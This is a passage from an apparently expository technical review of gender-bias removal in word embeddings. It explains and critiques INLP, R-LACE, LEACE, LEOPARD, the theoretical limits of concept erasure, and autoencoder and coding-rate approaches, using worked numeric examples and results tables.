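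The first component accounted for about 48 percent of the variance of the gender pairs, the first five for nearly 80 percent and the first ten for over 93 percent. Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, and removing any of the later ones alone had almost no effect on it. Removing more components sometimes lowered the WEAT score and sometimes raised it, in a different pattern for each embedding, and no single component had a strong effect on it. Words kept fewer and fewer of their original nearest neighbours as more components were removed.

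The result for direct bias is weaker support for the low-dimensional view than Kresin and colleagues think. The first principal component is the usual estimate of the gender direction, so removing it was bound to bring direct bias close to zero. The average distance that words moved also had to grow with every component removed. The loss of neighbours and the irregular WEAT scores are more informative because they did not follow from the definitions.

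The variance figures partly support the premise. Pairs of words gendered by definition, such as *he* and *she*, differ mainly along a few shared directions, although the first accounts for only about half of the variation. The figures don't cover stereotyped words such as *nurse* and *captain*, for which the evidence contradicts the premise. These words stay in their groups after the first direction is removed, and removing more directions changes their associations with names unpredictably.

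A single projection therefore leaves most of the similarity between *nurse* and *receptionist* in place, yet *It's All in the Name* (2019) found signs that hard debiasing removes too much legitimate gender information. The paper also questions whether a linear subspace is the right description of gender bias. Adding more directions from the same gender pairs is unlikely to solve the problem, because those directions describe how *mother* differs from *father*. Du and Joseph came closest to removing the stereotyped groups by taking their direction from the neighbours of *he* and *she*, where the stereotypes are, but this made the vectors less useful.

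## Removing many directions

INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and LEOPARD take their directions from stereotyped words, as Du and Joseph did, instead of from pairs like *mother* and *father*. Each uses words labelled by gender to find the directions from which a classifier can predict the labels. The aim, called concept erasure, is to change vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them, while keeping as much other information as possible.

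Removing one direction is not enough because other coordinates also correlate with gender. Each may predict gender only weakly, but a classifier can combine hundreds of them.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. Earlier methods treated *she* − *he* as the thing to remove. INLP uses that direction only to label the words, then removes every direction it can find that predicts the labels:

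1. Train a linear classifier on the labelled vectors. Its score for a word x is the dot product w · x, where w is a list of weights.
2. Project every vector off w. All words now score zero, so this classifier is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project again, and continue until a new classifier can only guess.

The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that score zero. Each new w is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single projection, whose rank drops by one for each w removed. A classifier with three labels (male, female and neutral) has three weight vectors, so one round can remove up to three directions.

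In the earlier example, *nurse* and *receptionist* kept a second coordinate of 0.6 after projection, and *captain* kept −0.6. A second round of INLP would find and remove that coordinate, along with whatever else the coordinate recorded about care and service.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method on GloVe and repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. When a program sorted the words into two clusters, a score for how well the clusters matched the gender labels fell from 100 to 0.31 percent, so the words no longer formed two gendered groups. WEAT with first names showed no significant association for career and family (p = 0.855), mathematics and art (0.302) or science and art (0.761).

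The neighbours of occupation words changed much less. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that *chemist* may still count as male-biased because it is close to other scientific words that used to lean male. Part of the remaining correlation may therefore reflect topic.

Removing directions chosen by their effect on a classifier lowered linear accuracy far more than removing directions taken from word pairs. Accuracy was 54.4 percent after ten rounds of INLP and 80.7 percent after removing the ten differences between the words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' pairs.

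### One well-chosen direction

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Later work showed that INLP removes more directions than necessary. To see why, suppose two female-labelled words lie at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and two male-labelled words at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for both female words and −1 for both male words, so the best linear classifier has weights (1, −1).

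After INLP projects out that direction, the four words lie on a line in the order male, female, male, female. A threshold can still label three of them correctly. The next round removes the only direction left, so all four vectors become zero.

A better choice is the direction between the two groups' averages. The female words average (1, 0) and the male words (−1, 0), so this direction lies along the first coordinate. Projecting it out leaves each group with one word at (0, 1) and one at (0, −1). The groups are now identical, and the second coordinate is unchanged.

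R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for such a direction by setting a classifier and a projection against each other:

min over θ, max over P:  Σ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is a word vector, yₙ its gender label, θ the weights of the classifier and P a projection that removes k directions. Training alternates between updating θ to reduce the loss and updating P to increase it. The goal is a projection after which even the best linear classifier predicts gender no better than chance.

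Projections are hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the required rank. An eigenvalue of 1 keeps a direction, 0 removes it, and values in between shrink it. A final step turns the result into a true projection. The loss did not converge smoothly during training, so Ravfogel and colleagues regularly froze the matrix P, trained a new classifier, and kept a P for which the classifier did no better than guessing.

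When the classifier is a linear regression, the direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the labels, so no search is necessary. INLP instead starts with the weights of the best predictor. In the four-word example, the covariance is (1, 0) and the weights are (1, −1).

Removing one direction from GloVe with R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 percent to almost 50 percent, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20 directions. When each method removed one direction, R-LACE lowered three WEAT effect sizes from about 1.6 to about 0.8, and INLP lowered them to between 1.0 and 1.2. The correlation with human similarity ratings on SimLex-999 fell only slightly, from 0.399 to 0.392.

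The comparison with Bolukbasi and colleagues' principal component method is less convincing. Removing up to ten components barely affected the classifier, but removing ten hand-picked differences had lowered accuracy to 80.7 percent in the 2020 experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues may have run the component analysis on the differences themselves, which would have discarded the direction the pairs share.

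Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected out the difference between the group averages instead of searching for directions to remove. This single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, though INLP had better WEAT scores. Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that INLP had found subtler forms of bias, because most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers had already failed.

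### LEACE and the condition of equal means

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why the difference between averages matters. Linear classifiers can do no better than ignoring the vectors if, and only if, every group has the same mean vector. The proof that equal means are sufficient has three steps:

1. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score for the group's mean vector.
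2. The usual losses are convex, meaning that their curves bend upwards. The average loss over a group is therefore at least as large as the loss at the group's average score.
3. If the means are equal, every group has the same average score. The classifier's total loss is then at least as large as that of a rule giving this one score to every word.

When the groups have equal mean vectors, no linear classifier can, by this standard, beat guessing, which means giving every word the same score regardless of its vector. Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between every coordinate and every label, which is easy to calculate and enforce. Equalizing the means of two groups requires removing at most one direction, and three groups require at most two, because three means lie in a plane.

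Many linear maps satisfy the condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the vectors least on average, measured by squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

The program subtracts the overall mean μ from x and applies W, a rescaling that makes all directions uncorrelated and equally spread out. Q keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes the difference between the group means. The calculation uses only averages and covariances, so it requires no training.

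In the four-word example, LEACE moves (2, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), and (0, −1) and (−2, −1) to (−1, −1). Each word moves a distance of 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. Projecting out the first coordinate moves two words by 2 and the others not at all, so the mean squared distance is 2. LEACE does better because it projects at a slant, setting the first coordinate to the value that the second predicts, while ordinary projection works at a right angle and sets the first coordinate to zero.

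Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on vectors from the language model BERT. After LEACE, a classifier did no better than guessing, though the vectors had changed only a little. LEACE also ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE. When they removed information about 18 parts of speech, LEACE lowered the rank of the vectors by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, and a classifier still did better than guessing.

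### What equal means leave behind

A non-linear probe can still distinguish two groups of words that have equal means. Suppose four female-labelled words lie on a circle of radius 1, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and four male-labelled words lie on a circle of radius 3, at (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). Both groups have their mean at (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the squared length is 1 for every female-labelled word and 9 for every male-labelled word, so a non-linear probe that learns this difference can label all eight correctly.

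The guarantee against linear classifiers is also limited because it covers loss but not accuracy. A vertical line at 2 has all four female words on its left and one of the four male words on its right, so it labels five of the eight words correctly. Ordinary training would not choose this line, because giving every word the same score has a lower loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes a similar gap for AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

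Real embeddings also contain non-linear patterns. A neural network recovered the gender labels from GloVe with 85.0 percent accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP, more than 90 percent after R-LACE, and 96.3 percent after LEACE. INLP probably leaves less for the network to use because it removes far more directions.

Non-linear probes can also fail to detect information that remains. In the INLP experiment, a support vector machine with a curved boundary predicted the labels no better than chance, although the neural network recovered them. Gonen and Goldberg had used that type of support vector machine to test hard debiasing.

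### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions

LEOPARD, the method in Saillenfest and Lemberger's *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), aims to find a projection that gives the groups the same distribution, not just the same mean, so that even a non-linear probe cannot tell them apart. The user chooses the projection's rank r, and training determines which r directions to keep.

LEOPARD stores these directions as the columns of a matrix U with 300 rows and r columns. The projection is P = UUᵀ, and the loss is

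L(U) = γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

The first term is zero when the columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as a true projection requires. The setting γ controls the weight of this term.

The second term is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. It depends on a similarity function, or kernel, applied to the projected vectors:

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

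The value is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. For two groups A and B,

MMD² = (mean k within A) + (mean k within B) − 2 × (mean k between A and B)

If the groups have the same distribution, words are on average as similar to the other group as to their own, and the expression is zero apart from sampling noise. For the two rings with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.29 within the inner ring, almost zero within the outer ring and 0.037 between them. MMD² is therefore about 0.22, although the rings have the same mean. With three gender labels, LEOPARD adds the values for all three pairs of groups. It also sums five kernels of different widths, so it responds to both fine and coarse differences.

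After training, the columns of U are only approximately at right angles, so UUᵀ slightly stretches or shrinks some of the directions it should preserve. An eigendecomposition finds r independent directions and the factor by which UUᵀ scales each, such as 0.97 or 1.02. LEOPARD sets these factors to exactly 1 and all others to zero. Saillenfest and Lemberger proved that the squared size of this correction equals the first term of the loss without γ, so when this value is small, the correction does little to undo the erasure.

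MMD does not explicitly force the means to be equal, and standard LEOPARD had trouble removing strong linear signals. A cascaded version therefore begins with LEACE, adapted to use an orthogonal projection. For three labels, this step removes two directions, and LEOPARD then chooses r of the remaining 298.

A vector projected to rank 125 still has 300 entries, but a program can compress it to 125 coordinates without changing any distance or cosine between projected words. Unlike ordinary principal component analysis, LEOPARD uses gender labels to decide what to discard.

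### Lowering the rank of GloVe

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested ranks from 275 down to 25 on 21,996 GloVe vectors labelled male, female or neutral by their original projection on the gender direction. The table shows how often a neural network distinguished male from female words, where guessing gives 50 percent, and the correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353. For the cascaded version, it also shows the overlap between each word's neighbours before and after erasure.

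| Rank | Probe accuracy, standard | Probe accuracy, cascaded | WordSim-353, standard | WordSim-353, cascaded | Neighbour overlap, cascaded |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 (original) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 275 | 88.8% | 87.3% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 85.5% | 80.6% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 225 | 82.1% | 71.4% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
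| 175 | 74.0% | 58.9% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 150 | 70.3% | 55.9% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 125 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 75 | 57.3% | 50.7% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 50.4% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 51.1% | 50.1% | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Gender becomes steadily harder to recover as the rank falls. The choice of directions also matters. At rank 200, the probe's accuracy is 77.5 percent with the standard version and 65.2 percent with the cascaded one. When two directions are first removed with LEACE, accuracy with the cascaded version falls to about 52 percent at rank 125. The standard version reaches a similar level only below rank 50, where it has lost most of its agreement with human ratings.

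Even the cascaded version must discard more than half of the directions. Its WordSim-353 correlation is stable between ranks 200 and 100, though the test used only 196 of the 353 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.04. Neighbour overlap, at 0.76, shows a clearer loss. Each word's neighbours are half of the whole set, so a random arrangement would score 0.50 and an unchanged one 1, which puts 0.76 about halfway between them. Saillenfest and Lemberger argue that orthogonal projection preserves the embedding's local structure, but it preserves distances exactly only between words that do not differ in the discarded directions.

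They also report MDL, which rises from 0.1 kilobits for the original vectors to 34.1 for the cascaded version at rank 75, then falls to 25.9 at rank 25. Accuracy is the better guide here. Sending three equally common labels for the 10,777 training words takes about 17 kilobits without a probe, so values above 17 probably mean that the probe makes confident mistakes, which add more bits than guessing would. A probe with only 25 inputs has fewer ways to make such mistakes. At rank 200, the cascaded version's MDL is already 19.8, yet the probe still distinguishes male from female words 65.2 percent of the time.

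No single rank suits every purpose. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest choosing the highest rank that keeps a measure such as probe accuracy within a set limit. With a limit of 55 percent, this would be 125 for the cascaded version, among the ranks tested. They also suggest plotting erasure and usefulness against rank and looking for a point beyond which further reduction gains little.

They state several limits:

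- LEOPARD needs separate groups, so it cannot erase a continuous attribute such as age in years.
- A projection can remove only whole directions. For the two rings, projecting onto any single line leaves the male words more spread out than the female ones, so the only projection that makes the groups match sends every word to the same point.
- Some forms of implicit gender bias may survive, because the tests cover only a few datasets and one technical definition of bias.

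Results on a dataset of tweets show a drawback of removing whole directions. Saillenfest and Lemberger tried to erase information about whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English. With the cascaded version, a probe could still identify the dialect with 77.4 percent accuracy at rank 100, and with 57.2 percent accuracy even at rank 15.

The results also depend on the probe, a neural network trained for at most 20 passes over the data. A larger network trained for longer might recover more information from the same vectors.

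### How far can erasure go?

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear classifier from recovering an attribute without destroying useful information in the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the attribute could be hidden in the vectors as if by encryption, so nobody could find it to remove it. Word vectors are unlikely to be that extreme, but testing more probes can never prove complete erasure, because all of them could miss an attribute that is still there.

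A more precise result concerns how much information can survive if erasure is perfect. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the bound

I(Z, X) ≤ H(X | S)

where X is the original word, Z its erased vector and S its gender label. The left-hand side is the information that the erased vector keeps about the word. The right-hand side is the number of bits needed to identify the word once its label is known. If Z reveals nothing about the label, it can only help to distinguish words that share a label.

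For word vectors, this bound allows most of the information to remain. Identifying one of 15,000 equally likely words takes 13.9 bits. If half of the words are labelled male and half female, the label accounts for one bit, so a vector with the label perfectly erased could keep up to 12.9 bits.

One way to reach the bound is to pair each female-labelled word with a male-labelled word and give both the same vector. If all the words are equally likely, any pairing works, so *nurse* could share a vector with *quarterback*. Such an embedding would reveal no gender and keep the maximum information, but it would be useless for comparing meanings. The bound is therefore of little use for judging how much meaning erasure must remove. If the words have unequal probabilities that cannot be matched across the two groups, the bound cannot be reached.

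The paper turns the pairing idea into a method and tests it on GloVe. The method leaked less gender information than INLP, LEACE and two methods based on coding rates, FaRM and KRaM. A neural network could rebuild the original vectors from its output about as well as from the output of FaRM and KRaM. Perfect erasure is guaranteed only if the probability of each vector within each group is known, and the experiment used estimates from a limited sample.

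Most non-linear methods still seem to leave some of the targeted information in the vectors. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested five earlier methods on BERT vectors for biographies and tweets. In their two main settings, the most accurate of several non-linear probes scored 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method was applied. They did not test LEOPARD.

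Akbari and colleagues also explain that kernels alone are not enough, because linear erasure in a kernel's larger space doesn't stop a non-linear classifier there from recovering the erased information. This may partly explain why Vargas and Cotterell found that kernels removed no more gender information from GloVe than a linear direction did.

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, trains a series of neural networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent. It brought the probes close to chance on all three of their datasets. The loss of other information varied with the model that produced the vectors. With vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek, and occupation labels to guide the erasure, Obliviator removed gender with only a mild loss of information about occupation. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss depends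 partly on how a model stores information and is not necessarily inherent in the attribute. They did not test GloVe. The steady loss of neighbours when LEOPARD is applied to GloVe suggests that gender and other meaning are harder to separate in its vectors.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) likewise describes the guarantees of existing non-linear methods as limited. Even a valid guarantee may apply only to the vocabulary as a whole. Suppose female-labelled medical words lie at 1 along some direction and male-labelled ones at −1, and the positions are reversed for sports words. If these four groups are equal in size, both genders average zero, so there is no difference for LEACE to remove along that direction. A program that handles only medical text could still use the direction to tell female-labelled words from male-labelled ones.

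Ravfogel and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020 and proposed training each round of INLP on examples from a single randomly chosen category. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also imposes its condition separately within each category of the task. Doing this for an embedding would require a list of topics as well as gender labels, and whoever wrote the list would have to anticipate how people will use the vectors.

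## Re-encoding vectors with autoencoders and coding-rate objectives

A projection deletes the same directions from every word vector, whereas a neural network can change *nurse* a lot and *queen* hardly at all. A network can also rearrange curved patterns such as the two rings of words, which no projection can usefully merge. But training a network requires a numerical goal that covers both what to remove and what to keep. Autoencoders keep meaning by requiring a second network to rebuild the original vector. FaRM and KRaM instead use the coding rate, the number of bits per vector needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision.

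Autoencoders and coding-rate objectives both come from data compression, which aims to make files smaller. In the GloVe experiments described here, though, the new vectors have as many dimensions as the old ones.

### An autoencoder that keeps some gender

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder E turns a vector w into a code E(w), and the decoder D is trained to rebuild w from the code. The code is usually shorter than the input, so the encoder has to discard some information. Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, instead used a code of 300 numbers, the same length as their GloVe vectors, and took the code as the debiased vector.

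Their training data consist of four word lists: 223 feminine words, 223 masculine words, 1,031 neutral words and 166 stereotyped professions. The encoder should keep gender in the feminine and masculine words and remove it from the professions. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

The feminine loss L_f uses a small network C_f, which reads a code and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how feminine the word is:

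L_f = Σ (C_f(E(w)) − 1)² over feminine words + Σ C_f(E(w))² over all other words

If C_f returns 0.9 for *actress* and 0.2 for *stone*, these words add 0.01 and 0.04 to the loss. Training adjusts the encoder and C_f together, so the encoder learns to keep feminine words recognisable as feminine. The masculine loss L_m does the same for masculine words with its own network, C_m.

The neutrality loss L_g applies to the neutral words and the professions:

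L_g = Σ (v · E(w))²

Here v is the gender direction among the codes, calculated as the average of E(*he*) − E(*she*) and similar differences. It changes as the encoder learns, so the program recalculates it after each pass through the data. Like projection, this loss is meant to leave neutral words with no component along the gender direction, but it penalises such components instead of deleting them.

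The reconstruction loss L_r is the squared distance between each original vector and the decoder's attempt to rebuild it:

L_r = Σ |D(E(w)) − w|²

Kaneko and Bollegala chose the loss weights using 20 words from each list. They gave the reconstruction loss a weight of 1 and the other three losses 0.0001 each. Larger weights on the gender losses made the decoder's reconstructions worse.

The neutrality and reconstruction losses conflict because the decoder must rebuild vectors that contain the stereotypes. An encoder can keep both losses low by shrinking the stereotype without removing it. Suppose *nurse* has a gender component of −0.4, which adds 0.16 to the neutrality loss. If the encoder shrinks the component to −0.004, this term falls to 0.000016, and the decoder can multiply by 100 to recover the original value. The encoder could also move the information into other coordinates. In both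 cases the code has almost no direct bias, but a decoder can still recover the stereotype from it.

A probe that predicts gender from the original vectors will also work on vectors that the decoder rebuilds accurately. Gender can therefore be predicted from the debiased vectors by decoding them and applying that probe. Kaneko and Bollegala did not train a probe to check how much gender information remained.

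### What re-encoding does on its own

Kaneko and Bollegala also trained a plain autoencoder with the same number of dimensions, using only the reconstruction loss. It received no information about gender, so it shows what re-encoding alone does to bias.

They measured bias with SemBias, a set of 440 questions with four word pairs each. One pair differs in gender by definition, such as *waiter* and *waitress*, one reflects a stereotype, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, and two are unrelated to gender, such as *dog* and *cat*. The program picks the pair whose vector difference has the highest cosine similarity with *he* − *she*. With a well-debiased embedding, it should pick the definitional pair. Forty of the questions use definitional pairs that did not appear in training. They used GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one coordinate, as a second starting point. The table shows how often the program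 picked each type of pair.

| Vectors | Definitional | Stereotyped | Unrelated | Stereotyped, 40 new questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GloVe, hard debiasing | 84.1% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 47.5% |
| GloVe, plain autoencoder | 82.7% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 17.5% |
| GloVe, gender-preserving autoencoder | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
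| GN-GloVe, plain autoencoder | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 17.5% |
| GN-GloVe, gender-preserving autoencoder | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 12.5% |

On GloVe, the plain autoencoder reduced the number of stereotyped answers from 48 to 36 out of 440, and the gender-preserving one, which adds three gender losses, reduced it to 35. The gender losses helped slightly more with the definitional pairs, where correct answers rose from 353 to 364 with the plain autoencoder and to 371 with the gender losses.

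These results are weak evidence that re-encoding alone removes stereotypes. The 440 questions combine only 20 stereotyped pairs with 22 definitional ones, so a change in one pair can alter many answers. The fall from 48 to 35 stereotyped answers was not statistically significant, and on GN-GloVe the plain autoencoder increased them from 6 to 7. The autoencoder's code was also no shorter than its input, so we can learn little from this test about what a shorter code would lose.

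SemBias also cannot detect the groups of stereotyped words that Gonen and Goldberg found after the *he* − *she* direction was removed, because it measures only differences along that direction.

Hard debiasing did badly on the 40 new questions, picking the stereotyped pair in 19 of them. This is probably because its list of gendered words lacked the new definitional pairs, so it would have removed their gender component too, leaving no definitional difference to find.

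The autoencoder caused a small loss of meaning. The usual similarity tests for measuring this loss rely on human ratings that contain stereotypes. In one list, people rated *sexy* as more similar to *lady* and *girl* than to *man* and *guy*, so a biased embedding can score well. Before measuring the loss, Kaneko and Bollegala therefore took every gendered pair in a list, such as *baby* and *mother*, and added its counterpart, *baby* and *father*, with the same rating.

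They conclude that their debiased vectors did best on all six balanced lists. This is true of five lists when the starting vectors are GN-GloVe. When the starting vectors are GloVe, the gender-preserving vectors scored 0.8 to 2.7 points below the originals on five lists and equalled them on the sixth. The largest loss was on the list of rare words, where the plain autoencoder accounted for 1.7 of the 2.7 points. Accuracy on general analogies fell slightly, from 70.3 to 69.9 percent.

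### Definitions in place of gender lists

Lists of gendered words help only with gender, and each other bias, such as race or age, needs its own lists. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, replaced the lists with dictionary definitions, assuming that a definition gives a word's meaning without its stereotypes, so their autoencoder is given no explicit information about gender.

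The definitions come from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The program turns each definition into a vector s by averaging the vectors of its words, with rarer words counting more, and then removing the direction that definitions have most in common. The encoder has two decoders. One, D_c, rebuilds the original vector, and the other, D_d, predicts the definition vector:

J_c = |w − D_c(E(w))|²

J_d = |s − D_d(E(w))|²

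A third loss penalises whatever in the word vector is absent from the definition. If u is the definition vector scaled to length 1, this remainder is

r = w − (w · u)u

and the loss is

J_a = (E(r) · E(w))²

If the encoder leaves vectors unchanged, the dot product equals the squared length of the remainder, so training pushes the encoder to shrink the remainder. Suppose *nurse* is at (−0.4, 0.6, 0.69), with gender as the first coordinate, and its definition points along (0, 0.66, 0.75). The remainder is then (−0.4, 0, 0), which is the gender component. In this ideal case, the method finds the stereotype without being given any information about gender.

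A word's vector differs from the average vector of a dozen defining words in many ways besides bias, including the word's frequency, its style and the facts a definition omits. J_a treats all these differences as bias. Definitions can also contain stereotypes. WordNet defines one sense of *nurse* as "a woman who is the custodian of children", and *homemaker* as a wife with an earning husband. Kaneko and Bollegala suggest this explains why some occupation words kept a high cosine similarity with the female direction after debiasing.

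Kaneko and Bollegala set the weights to 0.99998 for J_c and 0.00001 for each of the other two losses. They note that the losses have very different scales, with sizes of 0.005 for J_c, 0.269 for J_d and 21.2 for J_a. If these are typical values during training, J_a makes up about 4 percent of the weighted total and J_d about 0.05 percent. Reconstruction dominates the total, as in the 2019 method, so the decoder argument applies here too.

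The method allows a code shorter than the original vector, which would compress and debias the embedding in one step. However, the published experiments seem to use only codes as long as the original 300-number vectors. The encoder and the two decoders each have one layer, and a layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs has 300 × 300 weights and 300 offsets, or 90,300 parameters. Three such layers have 270,900 parameters, exactly the total that Kaneko and Bollegala report.

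The table shows WEAT effect sizes before and after debiasing, for GloVe vectors trained on web text and for two other embeddings.

| WEAT test | GloVe | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.86 → 1.85 | 1.91 → 1.87 | 1.65 → 1.42 |
| Mathematics and art, gender | 0.43 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.53 | 1.14 → 0.86 |
| Science and art, gender | 1.21 → 1.44 | 1.18 → 0.96 | 1.16 → 0.88 |
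| European and African American names, pleasantness | 1.33 → 1.04 | 0.46 → 0.16 | 0.79 → 0.46 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.48 → 1.54 | 1.46 → 1.35 | 1.29 → 1.09 |

The method raised two of the three gender scores for GloVe, nearly doubling one, and left the third unchanged. Kaneko and Bollegala nevertheless conclude that it reduces various biases in all three embeddings. In a second experiment, on a different GloVe embedding, the method lowered the mathematics score from 0.49 to 0.35 and the science score from 1.22 to 1.05. Hard debiasing brought the same two scores to −0.40 and −0.11, but it was built for gender and did not reduce the other associations.

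Results on SemBias also changed little. Stereotyped answers on the web-trained GloVe vectors fell from 12.0 to 11.4 percent, a drop of about three questions. On the coreference test WinoBias, the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences narrowed from 19.9 to 17.4 points for type 1 and from 13.6 to 12.5 for type 2.

The re-encoded vectors matched human similarity ratings much better than the originals. The correlation for GloVe rose from 60.6 to 68.9 on WordSim-353 and from 67.7 to 76.7 on a list of 3,000 word pairs. Kaneko and Bollegala attribute the gain to the information in the definitions. The gain doesn't show that the encoder kept everything useful in the original vectors, because new information could have made up for losses. No part of the method specifically makes gender harder to recover, which is consistent with the weak results for gender.

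### Adding noise to the code

Ordinary autoencoders can hide a stereotype in a very small number because nothing disturbs the code on its way to the decoder. A variational autoencoder adds random noise. For each coordinate, the encoder returns a mean μ and a variance σ², and the code is a random draw:

z = μ + σε

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Another loss, the Kullback-Leibler or KL loss, pulls every coordinate towards pure noise:

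KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 has no loss and contains no information about the word. With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the loss is 1.20, or 1.7 bits. Averaged over the vocabulary and summed over the coordinates, the loss is an upper limit on the information the code contains about the word. Giving this loss more weight therefore compresses the code more, much as in Gitiaux and Rangwala's method. But here the decoder receives only the code, so training does not push the encoder to leave gender out.

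Mishra, in *Reducing Word Embedding Bias Using Learned Latent Structure*, added the KL loss to the losses of the 2019 gender-preserving method. The approach also builds a histogram of the codes and samples words from sparse regions more often during training, so that common types of word do not dominate. This idea comes from earlier work on debiasing systems that handle images.

On SemBias, this method picked the stereotyped pair in 5.4 percent of questions and the definitional pair in 87.5 percent, compared with 8.0 and 84.3 percent for the gender-preserving autoencoder. On the 40 new questions, stereotyped answers fell from 6 to 3. These are the best SemBias results for an autoencoder that starts from ordinary GloVe vectors. But the study didn't test a variational autoencoder without gender losses or a version without resampling, so it is unclear which change helped. The KL loss had a weight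 of only 0.0001, against 1 for reconstruction, so a strong compression effect is unlikely. Mishra also reports no similarity test and no probe, so there is no direct evidence for the claim that the vectors keep their meaning, or that the method removes gender beyond *he* − *she*.

*E-VAN* (2023) applies a similar combination to static embeddings. It uses the codes learned by a variational autoencoder to set how often each word appears in training and how much weight it gets.

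In *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation*, Shin, Song and colleagues trained an autoencoder that assigns gender to some coordinates of the code and the rest of the meaning to others. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and a classifier helps keep the two apart. It flips the sign of the training signal passing from the classifier to the encoder, so while the classifier learns to detect an attribute, the encoder learns to make it harder to detect. The decoder receives both parts, so it can still rebuild the whole vector. This avoids the conflict in the gender-preserving method, where a single code must hide the stereotype and also contain everything needed to rebuild the vector.

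### The coding rate

The coding rate makes a decoder unnecessary, because a formula measures directly how much room a set of vectors takes up. For n vectors of d numbers each, arranged as the rows of a table Z, it is

R(Z, ε) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ)

Here ε² is the squared error allowed when someone rebuilds a vector from its stored form, I is the identity matrix, and ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. The determinant, det, is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues, so the formula can also be written as a sum over independent directions:

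R = Σ ½ log₂(1 + dλᵢ/ε²)

where λᵢ is the average squared coordinate along direction i. Each direction's share of the allowed error is ε²/d, and the cost depends on how λᵢ compares with that share. A direction in which all coordinates are zero costs nothing. If λᵢ equals the allowed error, the cost is half a bit, and if it is 15 times as large, the cost is 2 bits. Vectors that are similar to one another spread out in few directions and have a low rate. The formula is exact for vectors drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and gives a good bound for others.

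The rate within groups is the average of the groups' own rates, weighted by size:

R_c = Σ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ, ε)

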